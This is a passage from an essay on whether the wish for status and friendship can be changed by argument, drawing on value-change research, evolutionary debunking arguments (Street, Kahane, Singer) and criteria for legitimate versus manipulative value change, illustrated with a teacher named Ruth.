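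Other long studies found change in the same direction. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* found that power and achievement gradually became less important to people in two German panels lasting 18 and 26 years. In *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024) analysed 10,860 people from the same Dutch panel as Leijen and colleagues, because they worried that people who answer every survey for 12 years might be unusually public-spirited. They also found that people's values became more socially focused in mid-adulthood. However, they counted the question about social recognition towards achievement, not power, so the wish to be admired evidently doesn't fit neatly into either category.

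Different parts of the status motive can change in opposite directions during adolescence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, 465 high-school students answered a more detailed questionnaire four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The importance they gave to dominating others rose compared with their other values, while the importance of "face", or protecting their public image, fell, a difference that a single score for power would have hidden.

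These surveys show that many people come to rate recognition lower without anyone trying to persuade them, but the surveys don't show why. According to *The Structure of Value Change*, people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and age made little difference once the researchers took those events into account. People might also care less about recognition because they now have enough of it. A newly qualified teacher may be desperate for the head's approval, but barely think about it ten years later when everyone in the school respects her. If she moved to a school where nobody did, the wish might return.

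### Rokeach shows students a contradiction

In the late 1960s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach tried to change students' values by pointing out a conflict among those values. Other psychologists had created conflicts, for instance by getting people to act against their beliefs, but Rokeach thought people's values already contained contradictions they hadn't noticed. He expected people who noticed one to become dissatisfied with themselves and change their values to get rid of the feeling.

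Rokeach's students at Michigan State University ranked 18 values, and many put freedom near the top and equality much lower. According to Brown's *Attitude Change and Values* (1972), Rokeach told them this meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others. He added that the gap between the two values was widest among people who opposed civil rights. A control group ranked the values without hearing any of this.

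More than a year later, students who had heard the message ranked equality two to three places higher on average than they had at first, while the control group's ranking had barely changed. Rokeach also arranged for the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, to invite all the students to join for a dollar. The letters went out months after the experiment and didn't mention it. Over two rounds of letters, about a quarter of the students who had heard the message responded favourably, compared with about a tenth of the control group. Students who were only trying to please the experimenter would have had no reason to answer these letters.

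The argument was not very good. Someone can, without being selfish or contradicting herself, rank freedom above equality because she thinks everybody's freedom matters more than equal incomes. The message also grouped students who ranked equality low with people who opposed civil rights, which amounted to an accusation. The students may have changed because they saw an inconsistency, or because they were ashamed.

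Two doctoral students tried to find out which part of the message produced its effect. McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, gave 300 students different versions of it and tested them again four weeks later. The message had no significant effect if it left out either other students' rankings or the experimenter's interpretation of them. So students apparently needed to see how they compared with their peers and to have someone explain what the comparison meant.

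Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, got nearly the opposite result. Only one of four versions led students to rank equality significantly higher than the control group did. That version suggested a conflict between their values and their view of themselves, without mentioning anyone else's rankings. Neither showing students the rankings of a group they might want to belong to nor closely copying Rokeach's original procedure had a detectable effect. The country had changed a good deal between the two experiments, and a message about civil rights may have shamed fewer students in 1980. Still, the two experiments had conflicting results on whether seeing a contradiction is enough to change people's values, so it is hard to be confident that it does.

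The method has also worked outside politics. Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988), in *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, first found that people who succeeded in losing weight were more likely to rank wisdom above happiness than people who failed. They then told overweight adults this and asked them to compare their own rankings. Those adults lost more weight than others who joined a discussion group or got no help, though they may have been just as hungry.

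### Moving ambition up and down in an afternoon

Rokeach's list of values included both social recognition and true friendship, but he mostly aimed his message at equality and freedom. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues (2009), in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, addressed the wish for status more directly. They asked 175 students at Cardiff University to rank 16 values, then showed them a made-up ranking, presented as the average for students at the university. For some students, the top values in this ranking were ambition, success, social power and social recognition. For others, they were loyalty, equality, helpfulness and world peace. The students read a short description of people who hold such values and wrote down why their peers might hold them.

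Each student then ranked 16 different values. The figures show how many places the values of each kind rose or fell on average between the two rankings:

| What students believed their peers put first | Status and success | Concern for others |
|---|---|---|
| Status and success | +2.3 | −2.5 |
| Concern for others | −2.6 | +2.3 |
| Nothing (control group) | −0.3 | −0.1 |

The second list contained new values, such as authority and wealth in place of ambition and social power, so the students can't simply have copied the ranking they had seen. They seem to have moved towards a general outlook. Values unrelated to the ones their peers supposedly favoured hardly changed.

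We can't tell from the experiment whether anyone's ambition had changed by the following week, because Maio and colleagues measured it only once more, in the same session. They also gave the students only false information about who wanted status, and no reason to think it was worth less than they had believed. The students' wish for status went up as easily as it went down, much like the views of the people who moved towards whichever moral theory a chatbot argued for.

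Students may also have ranked some values higher just because they had been thinking about them. Psychologists distinguish between making a value more important to someone and bringing it to mind. A song about ambition, for example, might lead a student to rank ambition higher for ten minutes without making it more important to her.

### What other interventions have changed

Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 experiments that tried to change values on Schwartz's list. Most experiments worked, with small to medium effects. More than half tried only to increase concern for others, and very few tried to reduce the wish for status. Most participants were undergraduates, and most researchers didn't check whether the change lasted. Russo and colleagues included only published, peer-reviewed articles and acknowledge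 that unsuccessful experiments are less likely to be published.

The best evidence of a lasting change concerns benevolence. Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv designed a half-hour exercise in which Israeli students read evidence about the benefits of helping others, recalled a time when they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that kindness matters. In one experiment, with 58 students, those who did the exercise still rated benevolence values 0.43 standard deviations higher four weeks later than a control group that did similar exercises about personality. In another, they were also more likely to help. But the exercise combined arguments with happy memories and self-persuasion, so we can't tell how much the arguments contributed. It also aimed to make students care more about other people, which is different from making them want more friends.

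The largest change in how much people valued power came from an experiment that used no argument. Four volunteers in China lived for 180 days in a sealed habitat that simulated a space mission. Their ratings of power fell steadily and their ratings of benevolence rose. Russo and colleagues conclude that adapting to a new way of life may change values more than anything else researchers have tried. That is plausible, since trying to dominate three people you can't get away from is unwise. But the experiment had only four volunteers and no comparison group, and the volunteers may have gone back to wanting power once they had other people to compete with.

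In a Japanese experiment, 70 students imagined how they would feel if they fulfilled each of their values. Immediately afterwards, they rated the values as more important. Three months later, the increase remained only for protecting the environment, social justice and social order, which have little to do with status or friendship.

The psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson suggested one reason why thinking can change values. Most people pick up values such as equality and helpfulness from those around them and rarely hear them questioned, so they have never had to work out why they hold them. In Maio and Olson's experiments, students changed how important they thought such values were after writing down reasons for and against them. If this explanation is right, the wish for status may be harder to change by argument. People hear from childhood that they shouldn't show off or care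 what others think, so an adult who still wants to come first has probably been ignoring good arguments against that wish for years.

### Monks who don't believe in a lasting self

A stronger test of insight would use people who have spent years studying an argument against something they want. Tibetan Buddhist monks and nuns study the doctrine that there is no lasting self. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that a similar belief had made his own death seem less bad to him. If no single self persists from today until next year, it is odd to be terrified that the self will end. Fear of death is also one of the best candidates for an evolved motive.

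In *Death and the Self* (2018), Shaun Nichols and colleagues compared Tibetan monastics with lay Tibetans, lay Bhutanese Buddhists, Hindus and Westerners. As expected, the monastics denied most strongly that the self continues through time. But they were more afraid of death than any other group. They also said they were the least willing to give up some of their own remaining life to extend a stranger's.

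This doesn't show that the doctrine made them more afraid. People who worry a lot about death may be more likely to enter a monastery, and monastic training encourages people to think about death often. The monastics might have been even more frightened without their beliefs. They may also have accepted the doctrine as scholars without doing enough of the meditation that is meant to make it sink in. Still, if understanding an argument were enough to remove an evolved fear, we would expect to see that in these monastics, and there was no sign of it.

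The wish to think well of oneself is closer to the wish for status. Many teachers of yoga and meditation say that practice quiets the ego. Jochen Gebauer and colleagues tested this in *Mind-Body Practices and the Self* (2018) by following 93 yoga students for 15 weeks and 162 meditators for four. They questioned people sometimes after practice and sometimes without it. After practising, people had a more inflated view of themselves, for example when they compared themselves with the average person in their yoga class. The practice also became more central to how they saw themselves, which seemed to explain the effect.

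Gebauer and colleagues measured how highly people thought of themselves, which isn't the same as how much they wanted others to admire them. Their participants were also ordinary enthusiasts, and decades of practice might have a different effect. But the result is what we would expect if the wish for esteem is harder to change than what people want esteem for. For example, someone who stops competing over her salary and takes up yoga may come to pride herself on being less competitive than others in her class.

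### Being less afraid of disapproval

Psychotherapists have the most experience of using reasoning to change how people feel about what others think of them. People with social anxiety disorder are so afraid of embarrassing themselves that they may avoid parties, phone calls or eating in public. In cognitive behavioural therapy, they write down what they expect to go wrong, then test whether it does. A man who is sure everyone will stare if his hands shake might deliberately spill a glass of water in a café and discover that hardly anybody looks up.

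In 2014, Evan Mayo-Wilson and colleagues combined 101 trials of treatments for social anxiety and found that people who had individual cognitive behavioural therapy ended up much less anxious than people on a waiting list. But the man in the café may still want people's approval as much as before. He has learned that he was less likely to lose it than he thought, and perhaps that losing it for a moment is bearable. Someone who believes that argument changes only beliefs about means could accept all of this.

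The standard questionnaires don't show whether a patient's wish for approval has weakened, because they measure fear. A widely used short scale that Mark Leary published in 1983, for example, includes an item about being afraid that others will not approve of you. A patient's score on that item could fall because he wants approval less, is more confident of getting it, or no longer thinks disapproval is a disaster. To distinguish these explanations, therapists would also have to ask whether he enjoyed compliments less and cared less about being invited to things. They would usually worry if he did, because losing pleasure in other people's company is a common symptom of depression, and treatment for social anxiety generally aims to help people have the friendships they already want.

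Albert Ellis, one of the founders of this style of therapy, made the distinction explicit. He thought many patients were miserable because they believed they had a dire need for love or approval from everyone important to them. He argued, often bluntly, against this demand for approval, but told them it was sensible to prefer it. If a therapist like Ellis treated Ruth, she might learn to shrug off coming second in the school's results. The therapist would count that as a success even if she still hoped to come first next year.

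Therapy may also weaken the motive itself. Sinhababu counts an aversion as a kind of desire, so if the man in the café stops minding whether strangers disapprove of him, and doesn't just stop expecting them to, one of his desires has weakened. Perhaps most often the aversion to disapproval shrinks while the positive desire for approval stays about the same. To find out, researchers would have to measure the two separately in trials.

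### Do friends change each other's ambitions?

Ruth's friend might influence her more through their friendship than through the argument. *Value similarity in adolescent friendships* found that teenagers in the same class had more similar values if they were friends, and that power was one of the three values that distinguished the groups of friends in the class. But this could be because friends influence one another or because ambitious teenagers prefer ambitious friends.

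Researchers can survey the same classes several times to see whether friends influence each other's values or choose each other because their values are already similar. If two pupils had similar values before they became friends, they may have chosen each other for that reason, whereas influence is more likely if their values converge afterwards. In Dutch secondary schools, pupils' attitudes to gay people moved towards those of their friends, and there was little consistent evidence that pupils had chosen friends who already shared their attitudes.

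An analysis of 73 adolescent friendship networks applied the same method to Schwartz's values. Teenagers' concern for others moved towards that of their friends. There was no clear sign of this for power and achievement, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an equally strong influence. Shared values seemed to matter more for whether a friendship lasted than for whether it began. Friends may therefore be alike partly because teenagers who don't care about popularity, for example, drift away from those who do.

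If later studies with more pupils confirm that friends influence each other's kindness but not their ambition, that would support the idea that the wish for status is hard to change. It would also be a reason not to expect too much from Ruth's change of company. But a network study can't show whether pupils who come to share a friend's values were persuaded by argument or are imitating someone they like.

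### Learning where the wish came from

In an online discussion about AI and morality, one commenter claimed that understanding evolutionary psychology never or very rarely changes people's terminal values. Another had offered the example of a priest who reads widely, loses his faith and changes his values. The first commenter gave the usual defence of fixed values, that the priest had served God only as a means to being happy and helping people. The example also isn't about evolution, so it doesn't directly test the first commenter's claim.

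The commenter's own case was a better example. They intended never to have children and regarded this as a moral decision, though they knew it was silly in evolutionary terms. But few people would expect knowledge of evolution to make anyone want descendants. It is harder to say whether Ruth would want admiration less if she learned that she wants it because admired people used to have more surviving children.

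Nobody seems to have tested directly whether argument can weaken the wish for status or friendship. The nearest experiment on conduct is probably the appeal that told people why they neglect distant strangers, and it left their feelings of closeness unchanged. An equivalent study of status would teach some people how the wish for it evolved, teach others something unrelated, and measure months later whether a snub still hurt them as much. No such study seems to exist for status or friendship. There also seems to be no study that gives people a different good argument against wanting status and then measures how much they still want it.

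One experiment suggests that an evolutionary explanation could strengthen a value rather than weaken it. Bain, Kashima and Haslam (2006), in *Conceptual beliefs about human values and their implications*, found that people in Australia and Japan gave more importance to values they considered central to human nature. To test whether this belief made the values seem more important, they had 143 Australian students read about ambition, power, helpfulness or obedience, described either as part of human nature or as a product of society. Students rated a value as more important if they had read that it was part of human nature.

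The study had no group that read neither description, so we can't tell whether calling a value natural raised its importance or calling it a product of society lowered it. The students also didn't learn how natural selection might have produced the value, which could make ambition sound less noble. But many people take "evolved" to mean natural, and "natural" to mean a proper part of them. If Ruth's friend had told her that the wish for status goes back to our earliest ancestors, Ruth might have felt there was nothing wrong with it after all.

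## Does learning that a motive evolved give a reason to discount it?

Ruth might feel reassured to learn that her wish for status is natural, but she might not have good grounds to. Psychologists can study whether learning where a motive came from changes what people want, but experiments can't settle whether it should, because that is a question about justification. Some people who read debunking arguments in experiments changed their judgements or gave a little more to charity, but this doesn't show that they were right to.

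The origin of an opinion usually doesn't show whether it is correct. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from an agonising skin disease that made him loathe himself. Even if the suggestion is right, anyone who wants to reject Marx's views still has to find fault with his reasons. But origins sometimes matter. If a man discovers that he believes something only because of a coin toss, he should stop believing it until he finds a better reason, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true.

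An evolutionary debunking argument treats natural selection like the coin. Applied to friendship, it runs as follows:

1. Ruth believes that her friends deserve special concern because this seems obvious to her, and it seems obvious because of how humans evolved.
2. Evolution does not track the truth about what people ought to care about. It would have made this seem obvious whether or not it was true.
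3. Therefore, unless Ruth has some other support for the belief, she is not justified in holding it.

The argument doesn't show that the belief is false. It also fails if evolution only drew Ruth's attention to friendship and she then found good reasons to value it. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that is no reason to doubt relativity.

Kahane points out that the claim about causes is very ambitious, since most evolutionary explanations of particular judgements are only rough sketches. The wish for prestige, for instance, may be largely learned. But having learned it wouldn't necessarily help Ruth. If she got the belief that rank matters from staff-room gossip, she would still have to ask whether the gossip was any guide to what is worth wanting.

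### Street's dilemma

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, the philosopher Sharon Street (2006) uses evolution to argue against realism about value, the view that some things are worth wanting regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them, even on reflection. Callard seemed to need facts of this kind to explain why learning to love music is better than learning to be a snob.

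Street begins by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value, though mostly indirectly. Our ancestors inherited tendencies to feel that a favour calls for something in return. People's considered judgements, such as that one should return favours, grew out of such feelings and are not themselves inherited. Two of her examples are close to friendship and status. People in most times and places have thought that they have reason to treat well someone who has treated them well, and to admire someone who is altruistic. Street thinks that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, males might often feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral views would have been different too.

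Realists have to say how these evolutionary pressures relate to the truth about value. If they say there is no relation, Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. Ruth's belief that friends deserve special concern would also be true only by luck. A realist could reply that people have corrected for evolution's influence by reflecting on their values for thousands of years. But people can only assess a value by relying on other values, as Callard told Hanson, and Street argues that evolution has influenced those just as much.

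Realists could say instead that evolution favoured people who could see what was really valuable. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks a simpler one is better. On the simpler hypothesis, ancestors who felt that a friend's trouble called for help did better because they helped, and so kept friends who helped them. This explanation works whether or not friends really deserve help. By contrast, an explanation of why people can see leopards has to mention leopards, because they ate people who didn't notice them. The simpler hypothesis also explains why people tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. Many people now think this tendency is wrong, so an ability to see moral truths can't be what produced it.

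Street rejects realism because, together with the facts of evolution, it seems to imply that nobody knows what is worth wanting, which she finds incredible. According to Kahane, the philosopher Richard Joyce accepts the sceptical conclusion about morality but thinks people may have practical reasons to keep moral talk as a useful fiction.

### Discounting some intuitions and keeping others

Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use debunking more selectively, to argue that some intuitions deserve less weight than others. Singer discusses the two trolley cases in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). Most people would divert the trolley but wouldn't push the man off the footbridge, though each act kills one person to save five. In Greene's early brain-scanning experiments, dilemmas about close-up violence produced more activity in areas associated with emotion, and the few people who approved of pushing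 the man took longer to decide.

Singer's explanation is that our ancestors could only hurt one another at close range, so people evolved a strong aversion to doing that but not to throwing switches. He thinks it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and concludes that we should discount the reluctance to push. He keeps the judgement that five deaths are worse than one, calling it a "rational intuition" that he doesn't think comes from our evolutionary past.

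Greene makes an argument about distance similar to the one in the charity appeal about evolution. Someone living in luxury might know that evolution had left her unmoved by faraway children. Greene doubts that she could then say in good conscience that ignoring them was perfectly justified.

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick couldn't decide between egoism, the view that each person should do whatever is best for herself, and universal benevolence, the view that everyone's good counts equally. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to use evolution to settle the question. They think evolution can explain why people find it reasonable to favour themselves and those close to them, but not why universal benevolence appeals to people, because sacrificing things for strangers would usually have left our ancestors with fewer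 descendants. They think people grasp universal benevolence through a general ability to reason, which evolved because it was useful in other ways.

Hooker (2016), in *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*, takes their argument to be directed against duties of special concern for friends as well as for family. If the argument is right, Ruth could still believe that her friends' troubles matter, but she could no longer rely on intuition to justify thinking that they should matter more to her than a stranger's.

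Street had already considered the idea that knowledge of value might be a by-product of other abilities, as skill in astrophysics presumably is. She replied that such a specialised ability is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. Her comparison may be unfair if universal benevolence requires only ordinary reasoning. But while Ruth can use ordinary reasoning to work out that a friend and a stranger are alike in most respects, concluding that she should treat them alike also requires a value judgement that being her friend isn't a relevant difference.

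### Where the debunking stops

Kahane doubts that Singer can protect universal benevolence while debunking its rivals. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him that his garden is nothing special and he should count all the grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no improvement. Similarly, if evolution discredits people's concern for friends and relatives, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it better justified. An egoist could also reverse Greene's question and ask how anyone can in good conscience sacrifice her own welfare for strangers just because evolution happened to make her feel for them.

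Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, adds a problem that remains even if evolutionary explanations don't discredit universal benevolence. The principle requires people to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. De Lazari-Radek and Singer think suffering is bad, and hardly any belief is easier to explain by evolution. As Street remarks, a creature that enjoyed breaking its bones would have left few descendants. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the belief that friends deserve special concern, it should also discredit the beliefs that suffering is bad and that close relationships are good for people, which would leave benevolent people with no idea how to benefit one another.

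De Lazari-Radek and Singer had replied in advance that if every theory of well-being is open to debunking, none is worse off than the others. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about why their leader is great, then learn that they were all brainwashed. They shouldn't just resume the disagreement. Kahane is right about this, and the reply that suffering seems bad even after careful reflection doesn't help much, because many people find that special concern for friends also survives such reflection.

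A more modest defence of benevolence is that it is less open to debunking than egoism. Crisp (2025), in an essay also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, repeats his earlier objection that evolution would favour concern for relatives, with some bias towards oneself, rather than either benevolence or egoism.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, grant that egoism isn't exactly what evolution would select. But they point out that looking after oneself normally helped our ancestors to reproduce and that making sacrifices for strangers normally didn't. They call their argument "persuasive but not decisive". It is weaker still if the appeal of benevolence also has an explanation unrelated to truth. Hooker suggests that the idea of a perfectly impartial god may have helped to spread benevolence, and Andes (2019),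 in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that benevolence is open to debunking as well.

### Do friends deserve special concern?

Suppose Ruth's oldest friend, Miriam, is in hospital, and a stranger in the next ward is just as ill and lonely. Ruth has time to visit only one of them. She thinks she should visit Miriam, and she does. Does the evolutionary explanation of friendship give her a reason to doubt that judgement, or does it only explain why she makes it?

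Learning that a motive evolved takes away one possible ground for thinking it justified, namely that everyone shares it. Derek Parfit, whom Kahane quotes, thought that an evolutionary explanation of an attitude is otherwise neutral about whether the attitude is justified. If evolution would have made everyone loyal to friends whether or not loyalty is justified, Ruth can't treat the general agreement about loyalty as evidence for it.

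But Ruth has other reasons to visit Miriam. Miriam will enjoy the visit more than the stranger would, because she and Ruth have thirty years of things to talk about. Someone who counted everyone's good equally could accept this reason. People know what their friends need and can comfort them in ways strangers can't, so such a person would often have good reason to put friends first.

The dispute is about whether Ruth should still visit Miriam if she could do slightly more good by visiting the stranger. Ruth might defend visiting Miriam by saying that Miriam sat with her every evening when Ruth's father was dying. This reason relies on the judgement that one should return kindness, which is on Street's list of judgements that evolution encouraged. A realist who distrusts every evolved judgement can't rely on that one.

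Some realists reply to Street by starting from a belief they are certain of, such as that pain is bad. Evolution made animals averse to pain because pain usually accompanies injury. If pain is bad, then people came to believe something true, even though evolution wasn't selecting for true beliefs about value. One could likewise argue that if friends deserve special concern, evolution led people to that truth by making them loyal for other reasons.

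This reply may seem to assume what the debunker questions. Its defenders answer that nobody can show that the senses are reliable without using them, yet few people conclude that they can't trust their eyes. Kahane doesn't decide whether the reply is legitimate, but he insists that anyone who uses it to defend the belief that suffering is bad must let others use it to defend partiality. That seems fair, so the fact that friendship evolved gives Ruth little reason to discount it in particular. If she did, she would also have to discount most of what people believe is good for anyone.

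### The trouble with wanting to come first

A debunking argument about status would target the belief that high rank is worth having, which would have benefited our ancestors whether or not it was true. In a book passage that Hooker quotes, de Lazari-Radek and Singer list status with resources and power as things that improve the prospects of one's children. But the same argument applies to friendship and the badness of suffering, so it doesn't single out status, and a better criticism of status doesn't depend on evolution.

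As Ruth's friend told her, rank is relative, or positional. If Ruth's school has 30 teachers, their ranks run from 1 to 30 however well or badly anyone teaches. If Ruth rises from fifth to first, four colleagues each drop one place. If all 30 work an extra ten hours a week and improve equally, they will be more tired and their ranks will be the same as before. The pupils may benefit, which is a reason to want good teaching but not to want to be ahead.

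This doesn't prove that competing for rank does more harm than good. Ruth might enjoy being first much more than her four colleagues mind slipping a place, and people can enjoy a chess tournament that only one of them will win. But Ruth can't defend her goal by saying that everyone would be better off achieving it, because only one person can achieve it.

Ruth also needs a reason why the winner should be her. Crisp considers a choice between two outcomes that differ only in whether he or some other innocent person does better. He used to defend the rationality of favouring oneself, but now has doubts, because the only reason to choose himself is that he is the one who benefits. He imagines visiting one planet whose inhabitants throw away valuable things for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no extra weight to their own good. He finds the first group's rationality more open to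 doubt. If Ruth and a colleague are equally good teachers and would enjoy first place equally, her wish to win is a wish to settle this kind of choice in her own favour.

The criticism doesn't apply to every form of the wish for status. Thirty teachers can all respect one another, so wanting respect puts Ruth in competition with her colleagues only if she wants more of it than they get. Wanting respect and wanting more than others get may be hard to separate in practice, since people may enjoy status more when others lack it. Friendship is also partly competitive, because an evening Miriam spends with Ruth is one she can't spend with somebody else. But a friendship normally benefits both friends, whereas a rise in rank always pushes someone else down.

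Pursuing rank can also defeat a person's other aims. Ruth's boasting was losing her the respect she wanted, and Daniel, an architect, found his friends a little more guarded after each promotion. Some people, though, rise to the top and are well liked there. The criticism applies to Ruth only if she cares about what she is losing and the pursuit of rank is the cause. It would be just as strong if she had learned to want rank from ambitious parents. Evolution might help explain why she still wants rank after seeing what she loses by it, because natural selection favours motives that lead people to have more descendants, whether or not those motives make them content.

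### Desires and beliefs about what is worth wanting

A debunking argument shows that a belief came from a process that would have produced it whether or not it was true. A bare desire can't be true or false, as Hume's followers stress, so the argument doesn't apply to it. If Ruth simply likes praise, learning why humans like it doesn't reveal a mistake, just as learning why humans like sugar doesn't make enjoying cake a mistake.

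But Ruth probably also believes that coming first is worth giving up her Sundays, and that she will have wasted her career if she never does. These are claims, and she might be wrong about them. Kahane draws this distinction in discussing a preference that interested Parfit. Many people would rather learn that they had suffered great pain yesterday than that they will suffer milder pain tomorrow. An evolutionary explanation can't show that this preference is unjustified, but it can undermine the belief that it is justified.

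If the debunking argument worked, Ruth could therefore stop believing that praise measures how well her life is going and still want it. She would still enjoy it, but she would probably give up less to get it. Losing the corresponding belief about friendship might do more damage. Ruth would still be fond of Miriam, but if she no longer believed that Miriam deserved a visit, fondness might not be enough to get her to the hospital on a wet evening when she didn't feel like going.

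Human desires may never be completely bare. Street groups desires with the tendency to experience one thing as counting in favour of another. If part of wanting praise is that praise seems worth getting, the desire includes an appearance, and appearances can mislead. But a stick half under water still looks bent to people who know it is straight, and this does them no harm. So even if evolution makes praise look more important than it is, Ruth has no reason yet to give up her desire for it, as long as she doesn't trust the appearance.

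A better reason for Ruth to discount the desire would be that it hurts her. Street discusses patients in terrible pain who reported, after certain drugs or operations, that they felt the same sensation but no longer minded it. She argues that pain is bad at least partly because the person feeling it minds it. The same may be true of a snub. If Ruth could stop minding snubs without losing anything she cares about, she would have a good reason to try, wherever her sensitivity came from.

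### Evolved values as a starting point

Street doesn't want people to throw out their evolved values. She thinks things are valuable because creatures value them, and that nothing was valuable before there was life. One such view, which she gives as an example, is that a person has a reason to do something if she would still judge that she had one after testing all her values against one another and against the facts. Philosophers call the result of this process reflective equilibrium. Evolution gave people many of the values they begin with, but on this view it can't have led them away from the truth about value, because no such truth is independent of what they care about.

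People can still make mistakes. Street's example is a man who thinks he has a reason to treat people worse if they belong to a different group. He is wrong if he would reject this judgement on reflection. A value's origin alone never makes it mistaken, so Kahane thinks that philosophers like Bernard Williams, who reject independent values, needn't be persuaded by Greene's and Singer's debunking arguments.

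How a motive evolved can still matter to a person if her other values make it relevant. Suppose Ruth has always told herself that she wants to be the best teacher for her pupils' sake. If learning how the desire for status evolved makes her notice that she is just as keen to win the staff quiz, she may stop believing that her ambition is for her pupils' sake, and think less of it.

Most people would probably still value their friendships after this kind of reflection, since friendship fits well with the other things they care about. Ruth might give up her wish to come first, because it makes people respect her less and she doesn't like to see her colleagues lose. But a colleague who enjoys beating people might reflect just as carefully and keep his ambition, and on Street's view he need not have made any mistake. Realists think this concedes too much, because Street has to give up their claim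 that Hitler was morally depraved regardless of what he or anyone else would have thought on reflection.

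## When is a change of values a revision and when is it manipulation?

Suppose Ruth stops wanting to be the best teacher in the school and says a year later that she is glad. Her gladness doesn't settle whether the change was good, because she is judging it by the values it gave her. Someone a cult had indoctrinated would be just as glad. The difficulty is worse for views like Street's, on which what is valuable for Ruth depends on what she would endorse after reflecting. On such a view, anyone who could control how she reflected could decide what was valuable for her.

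Governments face a version of this problem when they nudge people, which means changing how a choice is presented without removing any options, as when a library canteen lists its healthy dishes first. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made nudging popular, proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge afterwards, with full information and time to think, that it had left them better off. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew explains why L. A. Paul and Sunstein later found fault with this test. Suppose a man wants to stay childless and the government nudges him into adopting. He comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, so it passes the test. But the government steered him away from what he wanted at the time, and he approves because the nudge led to a change in what he wants.

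Another of Pettigrew's cases, adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman, concerns Deborah, who has a virus. If she gets pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at about age forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She knows that if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't swap it for any other. She would therefore be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

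One possible test allows a change of values only if the person approves of it both before and after. Pettigrew thinks this fails too. Two yes-or-no answers leave out how much each life would matter to the person living it. A cult could also pass the test if its recruiters were good enough at making people want to join.

### Ammann's criteria

Nora Ammann judges a change of values by how it came about rather than by the value it produced. She compares two people who learn to love jazz. One sets out to appreciate it, as Bill does with classical music in Callard's example. The other, Elsa, joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but most people would object to what happened to Elsa.

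Ammann thinks the main difference is how far each person directed the process, and whether they could have slowed it, stopped it or changed its course. She calls a change legitimate if the person had this kind of control and illegitimate if someone or something seriously undermined it. Many cases fall in between, such as her third example, in which Finley becomes obsessed with jazz because a video site keeps recommending it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz either, and the site's owners wanted to keep people watching.

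These criteria let people condemn Elsa's cult without first agreeing whether jazz is worth loving. They also rule out some changes that many people would welcome. Ammann says they would forbid pressing a button that turned everyone against war, unless everyone affected could back out. She accepts this restriction because she thinks the alternatives are more dangerous. One reader objected that some good changes can't be stopped halfway, just as it may be dangerous to stop in the middle of a hanging bridge. The reader would allow such a change if the person endorsed it now and would still endorse it with more knowledge. Ammann saw the appeal but replied that nobody knows what a better-informed version of a person would accept, or whether there is only one such version.

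### Three ways for Ruth to lose her ambition

Ruth's change of values is legitimate by Ammann's criteria. She could check the claims her friend made over lunch, and she could have changed the subject, asked a colleague, or gone home and decided that her friend was wrong. If she later found out that her colleagues do keep a running tally of who teaches best, she could start caring about it again. The change would have been less legitimate if her friend had waited until Ruth was exhausted, or had known that the claim about the colleagues was false.

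Now suppose nobody argues with Ruth. She joins a circle of teachers who look down on ambition. They laugh when she makes fun of the teaching prize and go quiet when she mentions she has entered. After a year she despises rankings. Nobody forced her and she is free to leave, but she has let her other friendships lapse, so leaving would mean eating lunch alone.

Ammann's criteria give mixed results here, as they do for Finley. If Byrnes is right, people acquire most of what they are proud of in roughly this way. A rule against every value that someone picked up to win approval would exclude nearly everything, including Ruth's original ambition if she got it from a school that admired exam results. How the group treats doubt is a more useful test. Ruth has a chance to correct a mistake if a member can defend the teaching prize and still get invited to the pub. Otherwise, she will hear only one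 side and be penalised for considering the other.

Finally, suppose a drug removes the wish for rank and changes nothing else. If a colleague slips it into Ruth's coffee, the change is illegitimate even if she would have agreed to take it. But if she reads about the drug, thinks it over for a month and takes a dose that wears off overnight, Ammann's criteria seem to permit the change, because she has chosen the process and can stop it any morning. As one of Ammann's readers pointed out, antidepressants can also change what people care about, and hardly anyone thinks it illegitimate to take them.

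But the drug would work just as well if Ruth had taken it because of a silly argument. Any reasoning went into her decision to take the drug, not the change itself. So if a revision is a response to reasons, a change of values can be legitimate without being a revision.

A permanent version of the drug is harder to judge. Ruth could choose it just as freely, but she couldn't undo it if it turned out to be a mistake. The overnight version has a milder form of the same problem, because while the drug is working she may see no reason to skip a dose. She could guard against this by arranging beforehand to stop for a month every year and decide then whether to go on, when she would at least remember both ways of living.

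### What Ruth would want if she knew more

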